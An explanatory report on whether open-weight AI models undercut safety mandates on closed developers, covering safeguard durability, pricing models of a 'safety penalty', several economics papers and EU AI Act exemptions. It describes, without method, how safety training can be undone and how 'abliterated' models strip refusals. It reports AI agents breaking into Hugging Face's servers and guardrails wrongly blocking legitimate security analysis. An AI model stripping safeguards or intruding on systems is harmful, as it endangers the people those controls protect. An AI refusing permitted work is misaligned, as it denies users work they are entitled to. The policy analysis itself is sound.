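# Open-weight AI models as a way around safety mandates on closed developers

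## What is an open-weight model, and how could it escape a safety mandate?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter the model. A closed model stays on servers that its developer or a commercial partner controls, and customers can use it only through a service.

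The European Union and some US states have passed safety mandates for AI, which are legal duties on developers to test their models, document them, report on them or limit their risks. One argument for mandates is that a company that spends money on safety will lose business to rivals that don't, and a mandate that applies to all of them removes that disadvantage. Open-weight models may leave a gap because some laws exempt them, some of their developers work where the law doesn't apply, and users can remove protections from a copy they have downloaded. Closed developers, who must obey the mandate, might then cut back their own safety work to compete with freely available models that have few protections.

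### Weights and who holds them

Setting the billions of weights in a large model is expensive. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs very little by comparison.

A closed model runs on the developer's servers, which receive a customer's request and send back only the reply. The customer may use a chat application or an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Some closed developers also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, but the weights stay on the developer's servers. A user who downloads a model has the weights file and can run it without sending requests to anyone else's servers. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*,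 Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper, saying that some companies control all your dealings with the helper and others let you take it home.

Not everyone can run the largest open-weight models, because they demand a lot of computing power and expertise. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* when they ask who could misuse such models. Many users therefore go to a hosting provider, which runs open-weight models on its own servers and sells access. To the customer this looks much like a closed service, but the provider need not be the developer, and several providers can sell the same model on different terms.

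People often call these models "open-source", which overstates how open they are. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share an AI system for any purpose without permission. It also requires access to the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most published models come without the training code and the data. Meta's Llama models also have restrictive licences, so Bengio and colleagues do not count them as open source.

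For safety, though, the weights matter most. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that access to them is the key to repurposing a model, whatever else the developer withholds. It also argues that licence terms forbidding misuse offer little protection, citing allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models even though the licence prohibited it.

### Which safeguards survive publication

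A safeguard is any measure meant to keep a model from causing harm. Developers build some safeguards into the weights, by leaving dangerous material out of the training data or through safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. They add others to the service that runs the model, such as classifiers (smaller programs that screen requests and replies) and staff who watch for abuse and close accounts. Publishing the weights affects these two kinds of safeguard differently.

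| Safeguard | Closed model on the developer's service | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Stays in force | Stays in force, but a user can supply some of the missing information |
| Safety training | Stays in force, though users sometimes get round it | Present in the original file; further training can undo it |
| Classifiers | Developer can run them on every request | Work only if whoever runs the model keeps them on |
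| Identity checks and account bans | Developer applies them | Gone for downloaders; a hosting provider may apply its own |
| Monitoring | Developer sees how customers use the model | Developer sees nothing of private use |
| Updates | Reach every customer at once | Reach only users who install them |
| Withdrawal | Developer can switch the model off or restore an older version | Existing copies keep working |

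Two OpenAI releases from 2025 illustrate the last row. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. In August, it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that the model had over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI had no comparable way to withdraw it.

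Filtering the training data seems to be the most durable safeguard inside the weights, since a user cannot reactivate an ability that the model never learned. Safety training is much weaker. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples undid it. A developer can reduce the problem by releasing a model in stages, though it can no longer control access once the weights are public. Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote their framework, says that it gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners first and published the weights only after safety evaluations.

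A contributor to Tech Policy Press argues that the ease of stripping guardrails from open models is a poor reason to treat them differently, because fine-tuning can also remove safety features from closed models. Tse and colleagues concede that fine-tuning services allow this. But the developer of a closed model can still update its filters, revoke access or shut the system down afterwards, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes. A developer that has published its model's weights cannot do this for the copies people have downloaded.

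A would-be attacker will take the trouble to remove a model's safeguards, but an airline or a bank that wants a customer-service assistant has no reason to, and may even add its own filters. The danger from attackers is a reason to worry about open-weight models whether or not those models affect anyone's sales. The argument about competition depends on ordinary customers, for whom the relevant differences are price, refusals of legitimate work, identity checks, and how long a model takes to reach the market.

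### The safety penalty

The safety penalty is the added expense, delay, lower quality or lost sales that a developer faces when it takes safety measures its rivals omit. Researchers also call it the alignment tax or safety tax. The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* defines this as the additional cost of making AI aligned (roughly, acting as people intend), relative to unaligned AI.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, divided the burden of aligning a model into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The performance tax is any loss of ability compared with an unaligned version of the same model. Leike proposed measuring it by the extra computing power the aligned model needs to catch up. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. The development tax covers staff, computing power and paid human feedback. Leike guessed that for InstructGPT,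 which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 to follow instructions, this tax was between 5% and 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. The third tax is the delay from alignment work, which took about nine months for GPT-3, though by the time he wrote, OpenAI could do the same job in about three.

Some of this work makes models more attractive to customers. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to models of similar size without alignment training, because it was easier to use, and such training sometimes raises benchmark scores. The penalty comes mainly from measures that customers do not want, such as refusals that catch legitimate requests. Leike's example was DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator that launched with stricter limits than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. These competitors were then adopted more widely, though he called this only a correlation because the products differed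 in other ways. But he thought even a 10% penalty could be prohibitive, because customers who buy through an API can change supplier so easily.

He concluded that companies in a highly competitive market cannot afford a significant penalty unless somebody enforces universal standards. Suppose two developers sell equally good models at $10 for the same amount of work, and safety measures would add $1 to the cost. If only one developer takes the measures, it must either charge $11 while its rival charges $10 or absorb the difference. If a law requires both to take them, both face the extra dollar, which customers probably pay, and neither gains an advantage over the other.

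If a third supplier that the law does not bind sells its model at $10 or gives it away, part of the disadvantage returns. The residual penalty is the part of the safety penalty that remains after a mandate binds all closed rivals but not open-weight models. Its size depends on how readily customers would use the third supplier's model instead of the other two suppliers' models.

### Four routes out of a mandate

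Legislators may write an exemption for open-weight models into the mandate itself, because published weights let researchers inspect a model and let poorer organisations build on work they could not fund themselves. The White House's voluntary framework for testing models before release, briefed to industry leaders on 4 August 2026, covers closed models but leaves out open-weight ones, according to Park in *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review*. Under the framework, developers give a federal testing centre 30 days' early access for a cybersecurity evaluation. This imposes no legal duty, but a mandate with the same exclusion would apply to closed developers and not to their open-weight competitors. Exemptions can also be partial. In the EU, developers of open models that pose systemic risk, the AI Act's most demanding category, must still run evaluations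 and report serious incidents.

A mandate may also fail to reach the developer. Anysphere, the US company behind the Cursor coding tool, built its flagship model on a base model from Moonshot AI of China, as Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports. American legislators can regulate Anysphere but have little power over Moonshot, whose weights are already in the United States. They can restrict buyers instead, and a Department of Homeland Security order already keeps DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, out of the systems of federal civilian agencies.

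Users can alter an open-weight model after its developer has met every legal requirement. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing, trained a copy to perform malicious tasks, and published the model after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than what already existed. Hundreds of "abliterated" versions, edited so that they stop refusing requests, have since appeared, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. Few people need the skill to do this, because one competent team can remove a model's refusals and post the result for everyone else. CBS News found more than 8,000 results for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. EU guidance treats someone who significantly changes a model's capabilities or risks as its new provider, with a provider's duties, though an anonymous uploader may be hard to find.

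Customers can also switch from a model that the mandate covers to one that it does not. Hugging Face did something close to this in 2026 after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. Its investigators needed to analyze the attackers' code, but the guardrails on Anthropic's Claude models misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. No law required Anthropic's guardrails, but a legally required filter with the same flaw would push customers the same way. This route works only if one of the other three is already open, and it is the one that turns a gap in the law into commercial pressure on closed developers.

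### The claim as a chain of links

The full claim is that open-weight models set a low-safeguard floor, a level of safety that customers can always drop to by switching to a freely downloadable model, and that this floor leads closed developers to lower their own safeguards towards it. For that to happen, five things must all be true.

1. Open-weight models are exempt from the mandate, or their developers are out of its reach. The text of each law mostly settles this.
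2. They are close enough in capability to do the customer's work. Benchmarks give the capability lag, the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, though a customer's tasks may look nothing like a benchmark.
3. They carry weaker safeguards in the form that customers use. A hosting provider with good filters of its own would be evidence against this.
4. Customers switch because of that difference.
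5. Closed developers respond by doing less for safety. Shorter testing or looser filters would count, provided that an open-weight competitor prompted the change and another closed company did not.

Customers are clearly switching, but their reasons are much harder to establish. Airbnb uses models from the Chinese company Alibaba in its customer support, and DoorDash runs several Chinese families of models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China investigated such cases and concluded that cost, customization and near-frontier performance were driving adoption. None of these reasons clearly involves avoiding safeguards. In a July statement, the Homeland Security Committee did say American companies faced a choice between "expensive or restricted" US models and cheap Chinese ones. "Restricted" comes closer to suggesting that companies switch to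 avoid safeguards, but the committee was describing what it would investigate and had not yet made a finding.

A model may be cheap for reasons unrelated to skipping safety work. One is distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, which transfers much of the other model's ability at a fraction of the original cost. When the House Homeland Security Committee announced the investigation in April, it cited concern that Chinese companies were distilling American models without permission and selling the result more cheaply, without the original safeguards. If that is right, distillation both narrows the capability lag and weakens safeguards, so customers who switch for the lower price also get weaker safeguards. Losing these customers still puts pressure on the closed developer, but relaxing the mandate would do little to win them back, because most of the price gap would remain.

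The last link also needs to be stated more exactly, because a closed developer cannot lawfully go below the mandate, however low the floor is. It can therefore "match the floor" in only a few ways. It can drop whatever it does beyond the law, which could be a great deal if the mandate requires only documents and tests. It can lobby to weaken the mandate or to extend it to open-weight models, though extending it would raise the floor. It can withdraw from a country or a line of business. Or it can publish weights of its own and use whatever exemption the law offers. OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind have all released open-weight models, but a company can have many reasons for doing so, and these releases do not show that a mandate prompted any of them.

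## How does a free, exempt rival change what a regulated developer spends on safety?

How much a closed developer spends on safety beyond the mandated minimum, and whether it keeps selling at all, depends partly on what it earns from each sale. An open-weight rival limits the price the developer can charge. Many customers pay a hosting provider to run the rival's model, so the closed developer competes with the hosted price. A simple pricing model with invented dollar figures shows when and by how much an exempt rival hurts the developer.

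### How the open model caps the closed price

Take one unit of work, for example a million tokens, the fragments of words by which AI services usually bill. Five amounts matter:

- p is the hosted price of the open-weight model.
- g is the extra value the buyer gets from the closed model because it is more capable.
- r is what the closed model's safeguards cost the buyer, mainly through refusals of legitimate requests and delay.
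- m is the closed developer's running cost.
- k is its cost of complying with the mandate, per unit sold.

Suppose the work is worth V to the buyer when the open-weight model does it. Using that model leaves the buyer with V − p. Using the closed model at a price P leaves V + g − r − P. The buyer picks the closed model only if V + g − r − P is at least V − p. V cancels, so the highest price the closed developer can charge is p + g − r, and its margin on each unit is

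p + g − r − m − k.

Suppose the open model's price p is $2, the closed model's running cost m is $3, r is $1 and k is $0.50. The running cost is higher than the open model's price because the closed model is presumably larger. Without safeguards or a mandate, r and k are both zero.

| | Lead worth $6 | Lead worth $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest price without safeguards | $8 | $4 |
| Margin without safeguards | $5 | $1 |
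| Highest price with safeguards | $7 | $3 |
| Margin with safeguards | $3.50 | −$0.50 |

The safeguards cut the margin by $1.50 in both columns, because buyers will pay $1 less and each unit costs $0.50 more to supply. That is 30% of the margin for a developer with a $6 lead, but it turns a $1 margin into a $0.50 loss for a developer with a $2 lead. The lead needed to break even rises from $1 to $2.50, so a developer whose lead falls between those values can make money only without the safeguards.

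Some evidence supports each part of the price ceiling. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) compared commercial filters and found that stronger security often made a system less usable, which suggests that r is usually above zero. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the filters they tested. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of model prices, reports that closed developers cut their prices after each major open release, as we would expect if p limits what they can charge.

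The lead is harder to estimate because it varies with the task. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that even drastic differences in cost did not fully shift demand, and that closed models kept the high-value work. A developer can also increase g by selling more than a model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that open models compete mainly with the model itself, and less with the distribution, data and customer relationships that companies build around it.

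### Why the costs cancel between closed rivals

Suppose instead that there is no open-weight model and the closed developer, A, competes with a closed rival, B. Both have running costs of $3 a unit, and A's model is worth $1 more to buyers than B's. B cannot sell below cost for long, so A can charge up to $4 and earn up to $1 a unit.

If only A adopts the safeguards, buyers will pay it $1 less, so it can charge only $3. Its costs have risen to $3.50, so it loses $0.50 on each unit. If a mandate makes both companies adopt them, buyers meet the same refusals and delays at either company, and r no longer affects which one they choose. B's cost has also risen to $3.50, so A can charge $4.50 and earn $1 again. Buyers pay the extra $0.50 and put up with the refusals.

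With the open-weight model back at $2, B and the open model each put a ceiling on A's price, and the lower one binds. If A's lead over the open model is worth $6, A could charge $7 against the open model alone, but competition from B limits the price to $4.50. A earns $1 a unit with or without the mandate, and the open model's exemption costs A nothing. If the lead is worth only $2, the open model limits A's price to $3, and A loses $0.50 a unit.

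The residual penalty therefore appears only once the buyer's next-best choice is an open-weight model, and weaker closed developers reach that point first. When A leads the open model by $2, B leads it by only $1, so B breaks even without a mandate and loses $1.50 per unit with one.

### Fixed costs and buyers who differ

Many safety duties, such as testing a model before release or writing a safety report, cost the same however much a company sells. These fixed costs don't change the price ceiling or the margin per unit, but the developer has to recover them from its sales. If they come to $70 million, a developer earning $3.50 a unit must sell 20 million units to cover them. If its lead is worth $3, its margin is $0.50 and it must sell 140 million. A mandate whose costs are mostly fixed will therefore have little effect on prices and more on whether a developer releases a model at all.

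Fixed safety costs also put smaller closed developers at a disadvantage to larger ones. The same $70 million adds $0.35 a unit for a company that sells 200 million units and $3.50 for one that sells 20 million.

Buyers differ as well. Suppose half are banks that would otherwise have to build their own filters, so the safeguards are worth $1 a unit to them and their r is −1. The other half are security researchers whose work the filters keep blocking, and their r is 3. The average r is still 1. With a lead worth $2, banks will pay up to $5, which leaves the developer $1.50 a unit. Researchers will pay only $1, so they use the open-weight model, as Hugging Face's investigators did when Claude's guardrails blocked their work. The developer loses half its market but profits on the rest, even though a calculation using the average buyer showed a loss.

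The developer would earn more by dropping the safeguards, if the law let it. Every buyer would then pay up to $4, and the developer's costs would fall to $3. It would earn $1 from each of 100 buyers, or $100, compared with $75 from selling to 50 banks with the safeguards in place. If more than two-thirds of the buyers were banks, keeping the safeguards would earn more. The choice therefore depends on the mix of customers, and a developer can have less reason to loosen its safeguards once the customers who most dislike them have left.

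How much a developer spends on safety beyond what the law requires depends on more than its profit margin. Suppose a voluntary measure adds $0.30 to the cost of each unit and buyers are indifferent to it. Dropping it gains $0.30 a unit whether the margin is $3.50 or $0.40, so a company that cares only about profit, and whose buyers are all alike, has the same reason to drop it in both cases. An open-weight rival changes that company's decision only when the measure would push the margin below zero. Real companies may respond sooner, because some of their buyers will be close to leaving, or because managers who pay for extra safety out of profits have less to spend.

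### Switching costs and a lead that safety work can erode

In the pricing model, switching suppliers is free. But a business learns how a particular model behaves, where it fails and how to phrase requests to it, and some of that knowledge is useless with a different model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-period model of this effect. An incumbent developer sets a fee and decides how much information and access to give, a business adapts the incumbent's model for its users, and a competitor arrives in the second period. If the business learns enough that applies only to the incumbent's model, the incumbent does best to charge a low fee at first, because that experience helps keep the customer later.

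In the pricing model, a switching cost raises the highest price the developer can charge. If moving to the open-weight model costs the buyer $1.50 a unit, the developer with a $2 lead earns $1 a unit again instead of losing $0.50. This protection is weaker for new customers, who have nothing to unlearn. It also shrinks if experience with one model carries over to another, and Xu and colleagues find that an incumbent then has more trouble keeping its customer.

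The pricing model also assumes that the capability lead stays fixed as safeguards change. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) show in *Safety vs. Performance* why the lead might shrink. Two companies, an incumbent and an entrant, each train a simple statistical predictor. Each chooses how much of its data to label for performance and how much for safety, and tries to perform as well as possible without exceeding a cap on safety violations. The entrant's cap is looser because the public and regulators watch new companies less closely. Because performance and safety partly conflict, the incumbent's predictor falls short of the best possible performance however much data it has. An entrant with no safety cap can therefore match an incumbent that has unlimited data while using only a finite amount.

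Tightening the entrant's cap makes it much harder for the entrant to catch up. With settings the three researchers took from work on language models, halving the distance between the two caps multiplies the data the entrant needs by about eight, and by about 15 or more when the caps are already close. If these results carry over to open-weight models, a mandate that binds only closed developers lowers g as well as raising r and k, and even a modest safety requirement on open developers would slow them in catching up.

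It is far from certain that this result applies to open-weight models. The analysis uses linear regression in place of language models, leaves out prices, and assumes the entrant is a newcomer that faces little scrutiny and need not publish anything. It also fixes the safety caps in advance, so the incumbent cannot respond to competition by becoming less safe.

### When customers pay for accidents

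In the pricing model, safeguards are usually a nuisance to the buyer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) instead considers a market in which they benefit the buyer. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a customer-service chatbot. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs, but it sometimes gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, and the agency then suffers reputational damage or a fine. Safety training reduces these accidents, and the provider can do some of it for all the firms, while each firm can add its own.

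The provider moves first and chooses how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each firm over an access fee, the firms decide on their own training, and finally they compete for consumers. A firm's cost per unit of output is

a + b ÷ (firm's data + provider's data^ρ)^β.

The term a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, and b measures how much accidents add to the cost when training falls short. The exponent ρ is below 1 because general safety data suits a travel agency less well than the agency's own data, and β sets how quickly accidents fall as the amount of data grows. Each firm tops up the provider's work to a target level. If the provider does more, the firms do less, but the total never falls.

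In this model, the provider does not pay for accidents. It invests in safety because firms will pay a higher fee for a safer AI model. But bargaining gives it only part of the benefit, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole.

In an appendix, Tsoy adds an open-weight model and assumes it behaves like the provider's. Previously, a firm that couldn't agree on a fee with the provider had to do without AI. Now it can use the open model, which pushes the provider's fee down. The provider's safety investment doesn't change, because the open model lowers its total fees but not the amount that safety adds to them. For example, suppose that $1 million of safety training saves customers $3 million and that bargaining gives the provider half of any saving. The training raises the provider's fees by $1.5 million, which is more than the training costs. If the open model cuts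 total fees from $10 million to $6 million, the training still adds $1.5 million.

This result applies only to firms that stay with the provider. A firm that moves to the open-weight model loses the benefit of the provider's training and generally ends up with less safety investment in total. Lower fees also reduce the provider's profit. Tsoy finds that a strict safety requirement does the same and can drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy does not combine the two pressures, but because both reduce profit, a provider that could otherwise afford a requirement might be unable to once a good open model has cut its fees.

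The open model's safety also does not depend on the provider's spending. If open developers could distil the provider's safety training into their own models, some of the provider's safety spending would improve the models its customers could use instead, which would weaken its incentive to spend. This effect may be small for safeguards, which distillation tends not to transfer, and larger for capability.

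### When the duty falls on only one company in the chain

A safety mandate placed on the wrong company can reduce safety even without an open-weight rival. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's model for one industry. A regulator sets a minimum safety level for either or both. The two companies agree how to split the revenue, the developer builds in some safety, and the specialist adds more. Safer products earn more revenue, but each further step in safety costs more than the last. If either company walks away, both get nothing.

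In the paper's numerical example, with no regulation and an equal split of revenue, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.50. Each earns 0.1875. If a rule then requires the specialist alone to reach 0.49 and the split stays equal, the paper's formulas imply that the developer does best to build in no safety at all. The specialist must reach 0.49 by itself, so safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. This costs the specialist 0.2401 of its 0.245 share of revenue, which still leaves it slightly better off than walking away. The developer keeps its full 0.245. In the paper's own worked example, the two companies renegotiate the split after the rule arrives, and safety also ends at 0.49.

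Laufer and colleagues prove that some such weak rule exists for every split in which both companies get a share. A floor at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire in this way. Floors on both companies can help everyone. Requiring 0.5 of the developer and 1 of the specialist doubles final safety and raises each company's payoff to 0.25. Both would have preferred that outcome, but without a rule neither could trust the other to do its part.

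A law that exempted open-weight developers but put duties on the businesses using their models would be lopsided in the same way, and the developers could leave safety to those businesses. The paper does not model that case. In its model, the general-purpose developer takes a share of the specialist's revenue, and the specialist has no other supplier to switch to. Someone who publishes weights may earn nothing from the businesses that download them. Tsoy, whose model has several competing firms and describes costs differently, found no backfiring, so the effect may depend on the model's assumptions. The result is relevant to which firms a mandate should cover, but it gives little evidence about the effect of a rival outside the law.

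### When the developer can make itself exempt

A closed developer facing an exempt rival could also publish its own weights and claim the exemption. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines this choice. A developer with a finished model chooses how open to make it, from 0 (closed) to 1 (everything public with no restrictions), and a specialist then improves the model for its own use. The regulator sets an openness threshold, and a developer whose model falls below it pays a penalty representing the regulatory costs that open models escape. Openness improves the developer's reputation and lowers its hosting costs, but the developer gives up revenue from selling access.

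The developer is indifferent between staying closed and opening up to the threshold when the penalty equals

threshold × (developer's revenue share + starting performance ÷ final performance − reputation gain − hosting cost) × final performance.

If the penalty is below that level, the developer keeps its model closed and pays. The penalty has to be higher when the threshold is higher or the model is more capable, because the developer then gives up more by meeting the threshold. Suppose that revenue is split equally, the threshold is 0.5, the specialist changes the model's performance very little, and reputation and hosting have the paper's values of 0.15 and 0.01. The penalty must then reach 0.67 before the developer will open a model with performance 1, and 3.35 for a model with performance 5. If the threshold and the penalty are both too high, the developer withdraws the model.

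The pricing model also suggests that an exemption would draw in the makers of middling models first, while the leading developers stay closed and pay for compliance. A developer with a $6 lead would give up $3.50 on each unit by publishing its weights, so an exemption is unlikely to tempt it. A developer with a $2 lead already loses money on each sale, so it would give up little by publishing.

Qiu and colleagues leave out competition between developers, so in their model a closed developer's price does not fall when somebody else releases a good open model. They also leave out harm from unsafe models, which they acknowledge a regulator would have to weigh. Their result covers who will take an exemption, but it cannot show whether taking it makes the world less safe.

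### Whether buyers want the safeguard

Tsoy finds that open-weight models leave safety investment unchanged, whereas in a pricing model they can turn a developer's profit into a loss. The results seem to conflict mainly because the two models differ in who suffers when something goes wrong. In Tsoy's model the buyer pays for accidents and so wants them prevented, which would make r negative in the pricing model. If r is −1 in the example with a $2 lead, the developer's margin is $1.50 with safeguards and $1 without them. The developer would then adopt safeguards without any law, and the open-weight model would be at a disadvantage.

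The sign of r will differ between safeguards. A travel agency gains from training that stops its chatbot inventing refund rules. A filter that stops the same model helping someone design a pathogen doesn't benefit the agency, because the victims would be strangers, and it makes the chatbot less useful whenever it blocks a harmless question. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. He also assumes that further safety investment does not make the model less useful. Mandates on the most capable models deal largely with catastrophic risks.

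For such harms, the pricing model is the better guide, though it is crude. It predicts trouble when the open-weight model is the buyer's next-best choice, the closed developer's lead is small, and enough buyers dislike the safeguards. If any of these conditions fails, an exempt rival may cost the closed developer little. Laufer and colleagues do not help to choose between the two accounts, because in their model revenue rises with safety and the specialist has no alternative supplier.

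### The comparison with carbon leakage

Climate policy has a similar problem. If one country charges its steelmakers for the carbon they emit and its neighbours do not, buyers may import more steel from the neighbours, and some of the emissions move abroad. Economists call this carbon leakage and measure it as the rise in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home. An AI mandate could leak in the same way. If it prevented 100 harmful incidents a year on closed services, but customers who switched to open-weight models because of it caused 30 more, the leakage rate would be 30% and the net reduction would be 70 incidents a year.

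Leakage occurs when, for example, a carbon price shifts some steel production abroad, and the country loses some of the policy's benefit even if its own steelworks get no dirtier. AI use can likewise move to less protected models while every closed developer keeps all of its safeguards. The low-safeguard floor also requires closed developers to cut back on their own safeguards.

AI use can also shift to a rival much faster than steel production can. A foreign steelmaker may have to build new furnaces to take over a market, and it must ship what it makes, while a hosting provider can download the weights and rent chips. Shipping costs give the domestic steelmaker some lasting protection, but a closed developer relies on its capability lead, which a single open-weight release can reduce in a day.

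## What does the EU AI Act excuse open models from?

The European Union's AI Act gives open models a much smaller advantage than the full exemption from safety mandates assumed in the pricing model. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to produce two sets of documents or appoint a representative in the EU. It still needs a copyright policy and must publish a summary of its training content. The exemption does not cover the most capable models, so their open developers have the same risk assessment, mitigation and notification duties as closed ones.

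### The duties and the exemption

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and AI models. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a tool for screening job applicants, and a model is the component inside it. Article 2(12) exempts systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act. The law firm Orrick, in *The EU AI Act* (2024), calls this exemption surprisingly limited because it does not cover systems that the Act prohibits or classes as high-risk. It also does not cover systems that must tell people they are dealing with a machine, as the Chinese business site Huxiu explains in *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026).

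Articles 53 to 55 cover models and place the duties on the provider, normally the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges. Offering the weights for download in the EU counts as putting the model on the market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters typically takes about that much computation, so even fairly small language models qualify.

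A systemic-risk model is a general-purpose model whose capabilities match those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets this definition. The table lists each provider's duties under the European Commission's *Article 53* (the official text as amended in July 2026), *Article 54*, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. The notification duty comes from Article 52.

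| Duty | Closed model below the systemic-risk level | Free and open-source model below that level | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities, 53(1)(a) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for firms that build on the model, 53(1)(b) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy, 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content, 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
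| Representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere, 54 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notify the Commission, 52 | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including adversarial testing, 55(1)(a) | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks, 55(1)(b) | No | No | Yes |
| Track and report serious incidents, 55(1)(c) | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its infrastructure from attack, 55(1)(d) | No | No | Yes |

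Below the systemic-risk level, closed developers have no duty to do safety testing under these articles, so the exemption doesn't relieve open developers of one. A closed developer must document how it tested its model and what it found, but Article 53 sets no safety standard for the results. If a customer switches from a leading closed model to a small one, the Act's safety duties no longer cover the model they use, whether it is open or closed, because those duties depend on capability.

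The exemption also leaves businesses that use open models with less information. A closed provider must tell them, among other things, where its training and testing data came from and how it prepared them. An open provider need only publish information on using the model, such as its capabilities, its limitations and the tools it requires. A company that builds a high-risk product on an open model will therefore have to meet the Act's rules for such products with less help from the model's developer. That resembles the lopsided arrangement that Laufer and colleagues warned about, though the high-risk rules do not apply until 2 December 2027. Amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed them, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

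Excusing foreign developers from appointing a representative also makes enforcement harder. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can raise any compliance question with a developer's representative in the EU. An exempt Chinese developer must still have a copyright policy and a training summary, but the AI Office has to pursue the developer in China.

The Commission's reasons for the exemption are that open models contribute to research and innovation, and that publishing their weights and design provides transparency. Publishing these reveals little about the training data, so the two duties about that data still apply.

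### Which licences qualify

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. To qualify for the exemptions, a developer must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and share the model. The training code and data can stay private, so this test is easier to pass than the Open Source Initiative's definition.

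A licence fails if it lacks any of those four rights. Limiting a model to research or non-commercial use disqualifies it, as does banning redistribution. The Commission also treats a licence as disqualified if it requires further permission once a product passes a certain number of monthly users, as Meta's Llama licences do at 700 million. The Act favours open models because others can freely study them and build on them. A developer that charges for permission, or can refuse it to its largest rivals, withholds part of that benefit.

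The Commission applies the same reasoning to payment. A developer loses the exemption if it gives the model free to academics but charges companies, or if users must buy support to access the model. Offering the model only on the developer's own website, in return for payment or alongside paid advertisements, counts as charging for it. So does collecting personal data as a condition of access, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security. Developers may still sell optional services, including premium versions. A company can therefore give away the weights and earn money from its own hosted service, as long as customers can run the model elsewhere.

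A developer can keep the exemption while verifying who downloads the model, if the checks don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. It can also ban uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the ban is proportionate. A research-only release, which could be more cautious, requires more paperwork than a release to everybody.

### Where the exemption stops

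The systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP is 100 times the threshold for a general-purpose model. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching it or learning that it will. Companies allocate computing power before a large training run, so the notice may be due before the run starts. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts.

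A provider can contest the systemic-risk label, but the Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have removed the risk. It considers that a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing. A provider has a better chance if it can show that its model is not among the most advanced, a standard the Commission expects to rise over time. The provider must supply the evidence, and all the obligations apply while the Commission decides.

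This makes the capability lag legally relevant. An open-weight developer that uses 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP but ends up far behind the leading closed models could persuade the Commission to drop the systemic-risk label. With a qualifying licence, it would then owe only the copyright policy and the training summary. A developer that nearly matches the leaders would have a much weaker case. The systemic-risk rules will therefore probably cover the open models that compete most directly with the best closed ones, but not cheaper models that may be good enough for much ordinary work.

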